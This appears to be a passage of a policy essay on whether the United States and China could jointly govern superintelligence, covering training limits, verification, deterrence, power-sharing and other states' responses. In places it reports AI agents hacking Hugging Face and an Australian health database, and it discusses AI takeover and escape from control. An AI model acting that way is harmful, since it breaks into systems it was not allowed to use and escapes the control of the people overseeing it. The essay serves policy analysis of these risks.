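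A deadlocked council would also become less protective over time. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a limit left unchanged for five years would end up allowing models that would have needed 243 times the permitted computation at the start. A limit that fell automatically would keep tightening during a disagreement, but the two powers would first have to agree on the formula for lowering it.

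### A slowdown paired with export controls

An exchange in September 2026 shows how a proposal for restraint can deepen distrust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

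Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps rather than halting it. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

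But Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

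These requests are consistent if one accepts a premise that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) draws from the essay: companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow any further. A six-month lead, for example, gives them six months to work on safety. Anthropic had argued earlier in 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

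People in Beijing read the essay very differently. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It argued in an editorial that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found it contradictory to say that slowing AI requires China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models and would profit from the restrictions.

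China was not refusing an American offer, because Amodei doesn't speak for the US government and Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Guo called for all parties to work together, and ten days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a regular dialogue. The Global Times also had an obvious interest in discrediting export controls. Still, any joint council would have to answer a question from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

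Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticised an earlier essay of Amodei's for ignoring it. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. But dropping the chip controls unconditionally would also be risky, because China might use the chips to catch up, and on Amodei's reasoning the United States would then have no time to spare for safety.

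The two governments could perhaps trade chips for inspections, with Washington relaxing its controls in stages as China opened its data centres. Nothing in Amodei's more recent proposals suggests such a trade. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his second essay, in November, supports three bills to tighten the controls. If the dispute continued inside a council, China could refuse to lower the training limit until it got better chips, and the United States could refuse to supply them until China accepted the lower limit. Brazil, which has no part in the dispute, would have to wait for them to settle it.

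### Threats and promises

If the United States and China couldn't agree on a limit, each might enforce one by threatening the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the threat mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Suppose China sees that the United States is about to build a superintelligence. It may kill people in China if the Americans lose control of it, and the Americans may dominate China if they keep control. China therefore has reason to sabotage the project, by secretly interfering with the training or, if that fails, by damaging the data centres. The United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should try to build a superintelligence. This deterrence is appealing because it requires no trust and no treaty.

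Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat would be credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Each country's spies would probably not know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack. Mazarr thinks the result would be a "hair-trigger" standoff in which a misreading could start a war. He also argues that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, so neither had a reason to strike first.

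Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Because he accepts that promises alone would not be enough, he would also have Washington watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, Washington would make American society more resilient by dispersing data centres and improving cybersecurity and disaster recovery, so that the country would expect to survive a surprise and have less reason to panic.

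Much depends on how fast superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. The acceleration Amodei describes is evidence against a gradual arrival, although fast progress could still be uneven. If a country could go from slightly behind to helpless in a few weeks, its leaders would find it hard to keep a promise not to strike.

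Neither proposal would make the two powers stewards. Threats of sabotage might protect Kenya as a side effect, but they would not stop a project that both powers wanted, and Kenya would have no say over when to risk a war. Mazarr's plan is less dangerous, but it lets both powers continue towards superintelligence. It also relies on defences that poorer countries would struggle to afford.

### Inspections between rivals

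Two governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each can check what the other does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey how the United States and China might do this. They assume that a well-resourced government may be trying to cheat, so verification should work under "distrust and verify" as well as "trust but verify".

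Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would also track new chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Future chips could report their location, based on how long their signals take to reach servers around the world, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip.

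Next, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work in a facility that both sides trusted. The owner would then have to show that too little unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run. Since 10,000 H100s could pass the draft treaty's upper limit in just over two days, their owner would have to account for more than 99% of a year's chip time to rule out a single such run.

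A less intrusive method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data required for training across many groups. Inspectors would need to visit the site but not to read code. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could also help.

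Scher and Thiergart are cautiously hopeful. Most of the technical methods need years of research, but inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. Governments would have to want the agreement badly enough to grant that access.

Inspection would also be lopsided, because the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If inspectors failed to account for 1% of the chips in each country, the Americans would have seven times as many unexplained chips. To get that number down to the Chinese level, China would need American sites to be far more open than its own. The United States would worry that China has more chips than it appears to, since nobody has a reliable list of the smuggled ones.

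Inspections would also leak information unequally, because the country that is behind can learn more from visiting the leader than the leader can learn in return. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty would give up the American lead and that verification could reveal sensitive information. They think racing is worse, but an American official might reasonably want more protection for trade secrets before letting Chinese inspectors in.

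Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. But to Beijing, export controls would look a lot like the containment that the Global Times complained about. A fair system would probably have to guarantee China some supply of chips in return for inspections.

Inspecting each other might reassure the United States and China, but it wouldn't reassure other countries. If Chinese and American inspectors both reported no violations, a Kenyan official couldn't tell whether both countries were complying or had agreed to overlook each other's violations. Inspectors from other countries would need to see the same evidence.

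### Whether rivalry is a safeguard

Defenders of a duopoly can argue that distrust makes joint stewardship safer, because each power would stop the other from abusing its position, much as a legislature, a president and courts check one another. James Madison defended the American constitution in 1788 by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to expose an American company that broke the limit. A duopoly therefore has an advantage over a single steward, which would have no such rival watching it.

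However, Madison regarded these checks as secondary to the main control on a government, its dependence on the people. Congress and the president answer to the same voters, who can punish both for a corrupt bargain. The United States and China have no common voters, and most of the people affected by their decisions live in neither country. Their rivalry would protect those people only until the two governments colluded, just as competition between the only two supermarkets in a town protects customers only until the owners agree on prices.

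To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project would bring the two powers 30 units of gain and cause the world 100 units of expected harm, 22 of which would fall on them. Together they would have a net gain of 8 units. If they shared the gains and losses equally, each would come out 4 ahead, and both would approve. The other countries would lose 78, and the world as a whole would lose 70.

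Neither power cheated, and each was free to use its veto. The vetoes failed because they protect only the countries that hold them. The two powers would approve any project that brought them more than 22 units, but if nobody else gains, the world as a whole benefits only when they receive more than 100.

The kind of harm matters as well as its size. If the harm in the illustration is a 1% chance of human extinction, then extinction itself would be a harm of 10,000 units, and the two powers would bear 22% of it, roughly their share of the world's people. By contrast, they would bear none of the harm from a project that only let them dominate other countries.

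| Project | Gain to the two powers | Expected harm to them | Expected harm to others | Net for the two powers | Net for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of extinction | 30 | 22 | 78 | +8 | −70 |
| 2% chance of extinction | 30 | 44 | 156 | −14 | −170 |
| Domination of other countries | 30 | 0 | 100 | +30 | −70 |
| Harsher domination | 30 | 0 | 200 | +30 | −170 |

The two powers stop the project when the chance of extinction doubles, because the project then leaves them worse off, but they continue when domination becomes twice as harmful, because they lose nothing from the added harm. Other countries can therefore rely on the two powers' self-interest much more to prevent extinction than to prevent a concentration of power.

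Even with extinction, the two powers' interests match the world's only roughly. On these numbers, they would go ahead until the risk reached about 1.4%, whereas a council that counted everyone's losses would stop at 0.3%. The United States alone, with about 4% of the world's people, would tolerate a still higher risk for the same gain. Real leaders may be more cautious than this if they care about foreigners, or less cautious if they care more about their own power than about their citizens' lives.

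The two powers could agree to compensate others for expected harm. That would stop the project in the illustration, because a gain of 8 can't cover losses of 78. It would also help with some kinds of domination, if other countries could enforce the payments. But nobody can compensate people after extinction, so decisions that risk it need a vote or veto for someone outside the two powers.

The United States and the Soviet Union were worse enemies than the United States and China are now, but distrust did not prevent them from negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a pair when they wanted the same thing from every other country. That was a milder form of collusion than joint stewardship of superintelligence would be.

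### Sharing power in advance

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by AI itself. They also argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate its own development very quickly. One reason is that, before then, rivals don't know which of them will end up ahead.

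An agreement to share power over superintelligence would work like insurance for the United States and China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both governments think the United States has a 70% chance of winning the race and China 30%, and that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If they agree now to divide power 70 to 30, each gets the same amount on average as it would by racing, without the risk of ending up with nothing. Most governments would prefer that. Once the United States had clearly won, its leaders would have much less reason to sign.

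The bargain is harder if both governments are overconfident. If American leaders put their chances of winning the race at 90% and Chinese leaders put theirs at 40%, no division gives both sides what they expect from racing. They might still agree out of fear of losing, but Trump's remarks that the United States is ahead of China and that he wants to keep it that way suggest that Washington isn't looking to protect itself against a loss.

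A winner could also break its promise, since a superintelligence might make it strong enough to ignore everyone else. The two powers would therefore have to build the commitment into the technology beforehand. They could divide control of the system so that neither could operate it alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for current systems, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

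Even if both powers kept their bargain, other countries would get nothing unless the two chose to include them. The American and Chinese governments may not know which of them will win, but both know they won't be in the position of a third country such as Kenya. In John Rawls's well-known version of the veil, people choose rules without knowing what position they will have in society. If American and Chinese negotiators didn't know which country they would live in, they would have to allow for a nearly 80% chance that it was neither the United States nor China, and would be very unlikely to agree to divide everything between those two.

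Kenya would still benefit if the agreement ended a reckless race. But Kenya could lose some bargaining power, because the United States and China would have less reason to offer smaller countries chips, medicines and protection if they were partners instead of rivals competing for allies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want more than a settlement between two governments. They propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties within and between countries. These measures would make it harder for any one government to dominate. But China might see them as another way of excluding it, and enforcing a halt would mean having more sites to inspect.

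Third states have their own reason to negotiate early. The United States and China still need chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, memory chips from South Korea and chip factories in Taiwan, so those countries could ask for guaranteed shares of the benefits of superintelligence, for themselves and for countries with less to offer. They might lose that bargaining power once a superintelligence could design and build its own chips.

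## Whether other states would recognise the arrangement

A government that bargains for a share of a superintelligence's benefits may still believe that the United States and China have no right to hand out the shares. Other states could respond to joint stewardship in three ways:

- They could ask the two powers to act, for instance by slowing down their own companies.
- They could comply with the two powers' limits because refusing would cost too much.
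- They could accept that the two powers have a right to set the limits.

Other states would recognise the arrangement only if they accepted that the United States and China had a right to decide for them how superintelligence is governed. A state could ask the two to stop doing something dangerous, or follow their rules out of fear, without accepting that right.

A government that recognises the council, rather than merely complying with it, still has a reason to obey when the two powers lower the limit further than that government thinks necessary, or when their inspectors are busy elsewhere.

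No joint American and Chinese limit exists yet, so no other state has had to obey or reject one. The available evidence is what governments have asked for, which groups they have joined, and how they have behaved under pressure from either the United States or China.

### Requests to Washington and Beijing

A week before the September 2026 summit, the Sydney Morning Herald ran an article that the website Watching America carried under the headline *The World Needs AI Guardrails. Trump and Xi Must Now Deliver Them* (2026). The day before, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had endorsed slowing the development of frontier AI in her State of the Union speech. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) thinks such appeals had no effect on the summit.

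Requests like the newspaper's imply that the two presidents can and should act, which fits the idea that their countries have special responsibilities. But most people want them to use their power over American and Chinese companies, which wouldn't give either president a say over a laboratory in Melbourne or Munich.

Von der Leyen endorsed a policy, but she evidently didn't want to leave it to the United States and China. Five days after her speech, she signed a statement asking UN members to consider a new international institution for AI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed it too.

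### The Call for Control

That statement came from Norway and Finland. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada about the plan, and Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes a club of mostly Western leaders who think the United States is reluctant to address the risks. Støre said he heard Trump say that the only thing that mattered was beating China.

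The President of the Republic of Finland published the result, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. It is short and makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and outside evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
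- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The list at launch had leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen for the Commission. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the Call remained open to others. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives 22, perhaps by counting the 22 names on the launch list, which include two for Finland and one for the Commission.

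The launch list of 20 countries did not include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, France or Britain. Those 20 countries have roughly 500 million people, about 6% of humanity. They come from several continents and include both democracies and monarchies, but they can't claim to speak for the world any more than the United States and China can.

Støre complained that Washington was doing too little, and nobody was then proposing that Washington and Beijing should decide everything, so the Call does not amount to a rejection of a duopoly. Some of the signatories would probably be relieved if the two powers announced a strict halt.

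As a remedy, though, the signatories chose a common institution open to UN members. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves changes in the limits to a two-member council, whereas under the Call a model that crossed a threshold would trigger a meeting of states. The signatories left open the hardest question, which is who would decide anything at that meeting.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to the text published by the Dutch government. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". Read literally, this rules out a single steward and leaves room for two. But the signatories also call protecting the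 public a collective responsibility and promise to share incident reports and publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations.

The companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese company. The developers of frontier models committed to having ways to shut their models down, even during training, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate". So three of the largest American AI companies made promises to foreign governments without their own government joining. This gives third states some contact with the companies without going through Washington, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it can cut foreigners off regardless of what a company has promised them.

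### What governments told the United Nations

AI also came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights. In his closing remarks, which allAfrica (2026) republished from the UN's news service, he warned of a new divide in which a handful of countries and companies control the technologies that shape everyone's future.

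The 128 speeches are better evidence of attention to AI than of opposition, because the total includes both a president who spent one sentence on AI in farming and one who attacked American and Chinese dominance.

The Security Council meeting of 23 September is more informative because governments there said who should make the rules. Xinhua reported that France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control AI, and would accept only intergovernmental talks that were inclusive and based on consensus. Britain's foreign secretary focused on making companies transparent and preparing for accidents.

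France and Russia would both have trouble recognising a council made up of only the United States and China, but for nearly opposite reasons. A French official could object that the council was too small. Russia's position implies that even a council of 190 states would have no right to set limits for a laboratory in Moscow without Russia's agreement. If the US-Chinese council collapsed, France and Russia would not agree on what should replace it.

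France, Britain and Russia would also lose influence, because their Security Council vetoes would matter less if the United States and China took the most important security decisions elsewhere. When these three states defend the United Nations, they are partly defending their own privileges, so states without a veto may not be persuaded.

Pakistan has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council to protect. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that week that AI must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also warned against technological exclusion, welcomed the UN's first dialogue on governing AI and backed a China-led initiative for global cooperation. Dar apparently saw no conflict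 between supporting Beijing's diplomacy and wanting a larger role for other countries.

Some of the sharpest warnings about concentrated power came from people who don't represent a state. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke of an asymmetry "between a few countries and the rest of the world", according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He proposed more open-source AI, which would make a halt harder to enforce. His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal, but many poorer governments also want more open-source AI.

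### China's organisation

Those governments now have an intergovernmental body that promises it to them. García Herrero describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as centred on open-source models and the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). China proposed it in 2025 but couldn't get formal approval that year. In July 2026 it had 29 founding members, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

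Sources differ on when the organisation was founded. García Herrero gives 29 July, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East puts the signing before that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Both could be right if the members signed first and launched the organisation afterwards.

A country can join an organisation because it wants a vote or money, or because staying out would annoy the host. Membership therefore doesn't prove that all 29 countries accept China's leadership, though China might present it that way. A few may accept it, perhaps including Belarus and Cuba, which have few other powerful friends.

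Money is probably part of why countries joined. Xi promised five years of support for AI in developing countries, including 5,000 research projects, training programmes and cooperation centres. But he made the offer to regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, most of whose members had not signed. If countries can get Chinese help without joining, those that joined presumably wanted something more, though they may just have hoped to get that help first.

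How much influence a seat gives depends on the voting rules. If each member had one vote, Brazil would formally have as much say as China, and ten African states voting together would have a third of the votes. A consensus rule would let any member block a decision. If votes were weighted by financial contributions, China would dominate, and membership would look much more like deference. Even with equal votes, the country that pays for the headquarters and supplies the models would have more influence than the others.

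Joining a Chinese organisation doesn't show that a state would accept joint stewardship by China and the United States. Xi told the conference that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not a "solo performance" by one country. A member that took him seriously would have reason to feel cheated if China then settled the future of AI with the United States. The organisation might also make such an arrangement harder for China, because a halt would stop Chinese companies from training the larger open models that its partners had joined to get.

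### Europe's complaint

García Herrero, an economist, puts Europe in what she calls the "N-2" group, meaning everyone except the two powers. Europe has a large economy but lags far behind the two in compute and frontier models, and it takes no part in their talks on AI. She notes that the EU's AI Act already provides for much of what advocates of a slowdown want, including model evaluation and incident reporting, but neither power is willing to use it. She expects a world in which the two manage their own incidents, each leads a group of friendly states, and the EU regulates AI products made elsewhere.

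"Rules without leverage are not governance," she writes, but this seems to underrate Europe's leverage. The Netherlands can delay the world's supply of advanced chipmaking machines, and the European Union is a market of 449 million people that American companies want to sell to. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The EU could do that, and exclusion would matter to the companies. A small country like Moldova would find it much harder to do alone.

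Europe could use this leverage to oppose a duopoly or trade it for a better position within one. European governments have often made that kind of trade with Washington. The Commission's signature on the Call suggests that they would like a proper institution, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to get one.

### India, Brazil and African states

India's leaders talk about access at least as much as about danger. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance is also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". A halt run by two countries that already have the best models would conflict with that aim, because India would have to stop before it had caught up. India could hold out against such an arrangement for decades, as it has with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which it considers unfair, and it is richer now than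 it was when that treaty opened for signature in 1968.

In July 2025, Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become "a privilege of a few countries" or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. The leaders, including those of India and China, adopted a declaration calling for AI governance with "the United Nations at its core". Brazil has since joined China's organisation. Going by Lula's words, a two-country council would be objectionable even if Brazil were on good terms with both members.

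African governments have not taken a common position. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, and ten African states helped found China's organisation. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, which includes a demand that countries "across all regions" get access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. If Kenya had its own evaluators, its government could check what the stewards told it, which no Kenyan official can do today.

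The African Union has also spent two decades asking for at least two permanent seats on the Security Council, with the same veto as the other permanent members. Rahman called Africa's continued exclusion an injustice. States that still object to how permanent seats were allocated in 1945 are unlikely to welcome a new council with only two members.

James Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines, and is mainly angry with American companies and the White House. Within a few days, company executives had asked the Security Council for rules and signed Trump's voluntary accord, while planning a standards body of their own. Görgen complains that the rest of the world was absent from the meetings behind these decisions. China was also absent from the White House lunch, so this was exclusion by one country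 and its companies. Including China would have added another government, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in Brasília or Nairobi.

### What governments sign and what they do

These statements contain many requests for the two powers to act and many demands for a share in the decisions. It is hard to find a government that says Washington and Beijing should decide on its behalf. However, such statements require little commitment. The Call obliges nobody to spend money, refuse a chip shipment or offend the United States.

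Several signatories have meanwhile moved closer to Washington. Pax Silica is an American-led group that coordinates the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. It had fourteen members when Norway joined in May 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Excluding the United States, the states that had joined Pax Silica by then, signed the Call at its launch, or signed in Paris number 30 in total.

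| States | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November | Pax Silica, by May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bahrain, Canada, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany, Kenya, South Africa and nine others | Yes | No | No |
| Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| France, Sierra Leone | No | Yes | No |
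| India, South Korea and four others | No | No | Yes |

Both governments that led the Call are in the American group. Norway's trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, said that Pax Silica would strengthen the country's economic security, and a government can consistently want both secure supplies and international rules. But if the United States made those supplies depend on accepting a duopoly, Norway would have to choose between them. The British and Norwegian governments have also made their own arrangement. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers compute and defence as well as international governance, which may be a modest form of insurance.

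The Netherlands and Japan joined many of the American export controls on China without much enthusiasm and at some cost to their own companies. They did so under pressure from Washington alone, and other states would probably go along with much more if the United States and China insisted on it together.

Other states might also have fewer alternatives under a joint arrangement. García Herrero reports that a year before the summit, American models handled about 70% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. By September 2026 the figure was nearer 30%, with Chinese models filling every price range below the frontier. A customer in Jakarta who dislikes Washington's terms can often switch to a Chinese model, but switching wouldn't help if both countries enforced the same terms.

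Scher and colleagues expect states to join because the coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. They may well be right that states would sign, particularly after a serious accident, when frightened governments may put off the question of who sits on the council. In 1968 many governments objected to the non-proliferation treaty before they signed it.

The meaning of such signatures would depend on why governments signed. A government that joins for chips will stay as long as the chips are worth more than what it gave up, and it will reconsider each time the limit falls. One that joins because it believes the halt protects its people has a better reason to stay, but it could still think the wrong people are running the halt. Recognition might grow in either case if the two powers kept their promises for years and let others check. It could also shrink, as it did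 for the nuclear powers when they were slow to disarm.

### What non-recognition would cost

Even if the two powers could get compliance without recognition, it would take more enforcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden training run is worth 10 units to a government and that the penalty is a loss of 50. A government deterred only by the penalty will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 20% chance of catching it. If it also recognises the council and counts defiance itself as a loss of 6, an 8% chance is enough to deter it.

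Other states' views also matter because those states help impose the penalty. If half the cheat's trading partners thought the council had no right to order sanctions and kept trading, the penalty might fall to 25. Inspectors would then need a 40% chance of catching the cheat. That will be harder to achieve as training gets cheaper and secret projects get smaller.

A single state can also break a halt on superintelligence. If 40 states could each host a secret project, and each independently had a 1% chance of starting one in any given year, the chance that at least one would start within ten years is about 98%. With an annual chance of 0.1%, it would be about 33%. Inspectors could still stop some of these projects, and real governments influence one another, but a small improvement in each state's willingness to comply would greatly reduce the overall risk.

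Some rivals might work in the open. If states outside the two powers pooled a tenth of their compute and could link the chips, they could pass the draft treaty's upper limit in under two hours. That limit is a long way from superintelligence, and the group would struggle to get new chips. But governments that feared Washington and Beijing were secretly building a superintelligence would have a strong motive to try.

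The two powers would also need help that is hard to get by force. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government database of health statistics. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. The new channel between the United States and China doesn't oblige either country to tell Australia about the next case. But some traces of such a break-in are on Australian computers, and a council trying to work out what a runaway system had done would need Australia to hand them over promptly.

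Third states have a reason not to defy the arrangement openly, since their own people would also die if a halt failed. Any refusal would more likely be quiet. Customs officers might check fewer containers, incident reports might arrive a month late, and inspectors might wait months for visas. The two powers could punish a government that announced it was leaving, but they would find it much harder to prove that a slow government was delaying on purpose.

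## Wider arrangements compared with a duopoly

A duopoly that many states would quietly resist might still be the best arrangement available. Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit depends on which other arrangements states could realistically set up, so the alternatives need as much scrutiny as the duopoly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty accepts that the Executive Council may never grow beyond the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so either member could presumably keep a third state out permanently. Other parties would have representatives in the division that decides which research to restrict, but either power could veto the division's decisions.

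### One state, or no agreement

If the United States won the race outright, its government, or whoever controlled the superintelligence, would decide everything. This has some advantages over sharing power among many states, which Forethought, a research group in Oxford, notes in its newsletter can make war more likely and push rivals to build dangerous technology faster. But if one state dominates the world, a failure of its political system affects everyone.

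Other states could try to constrain the winner of the race to superintelligence in advance. Forethought suggests that allies who supply chips might demand kill switches on American data centres and a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush those allies. It concedes that the refusal would be very hard to guarantee, because the United States would have to be unable to retrain the system, turn it off or build a stronger one. Checking this would be like working out "who would win this civil war".

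Without an agreement, companies would decide what to build and when, within their own governments' rules. Scher and colleagues expect that perhaps one to ten people would then control a superintelligence. Competition might produce more innovation than a government project, and would leave any one government with less power. But no company can stop the others, and one that slows down for safety falls behind those that don't. Companies could spread the profits by selling shares abroad, but small foreign shareholders couldn't stop a training run.

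### A treaty among middle powers

Middle powers that do nothing will probably have to side with one of the leaders. Supporters of a treaty among middle powers call this the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. The wager also depends on the winner keeping control of the AI it has built, and the weaker state has little influence over that.

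The proposed treaty would let middle powers act without waiting for the United States or China. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country exceeded agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence against that country's AI project. Because the treaty would fix the limits and penalties in advance, members would have little to vote on.

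The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population, so that early joiners wouldn't face retaliation alone. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have well over 20% of world GDP but only about 9% of the population, so they would need India, or about four countries the size of Brazil or Indonesia. The population condition makes the treaty harder to start, but gives its members a better claim to speak for others than a club of rich democracies would have.

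The treaty would be hard to enforce against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Washington could pressure members one at a time, for example by threatening South Korea with tariffs, until some left. A government that thought it was a year from superintelligence might accept a year of isolation. The threat of force is hardly credible against nuclear-armed states, and it raises the same legal problems as the institute's draft. The treaty would work best early, while both countries still need foreign chipmaking equipment and don't expect to win the race to superintelligence soon.

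The treaty could also lead to a broader arrangement, because it is meant to bring countries into a system of inspections such as the one in the institute's draft. The middle powers could start by applying pressure and later join the United States and China in the same halt.

### A partnership to build frontier models

Other researchers want middle powers to build frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bridge powers" for countries that have real AI capabilities but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. These countries can buy American or Chinese systems and become dependent, or limit their use and become weak. Those that depend on foreign systems can lose access to them. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) recounts that in June 2026 the European Union's cybersecurity agency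 and NATO lost access to Mythos 5 ten days after Anthropic had offered it.

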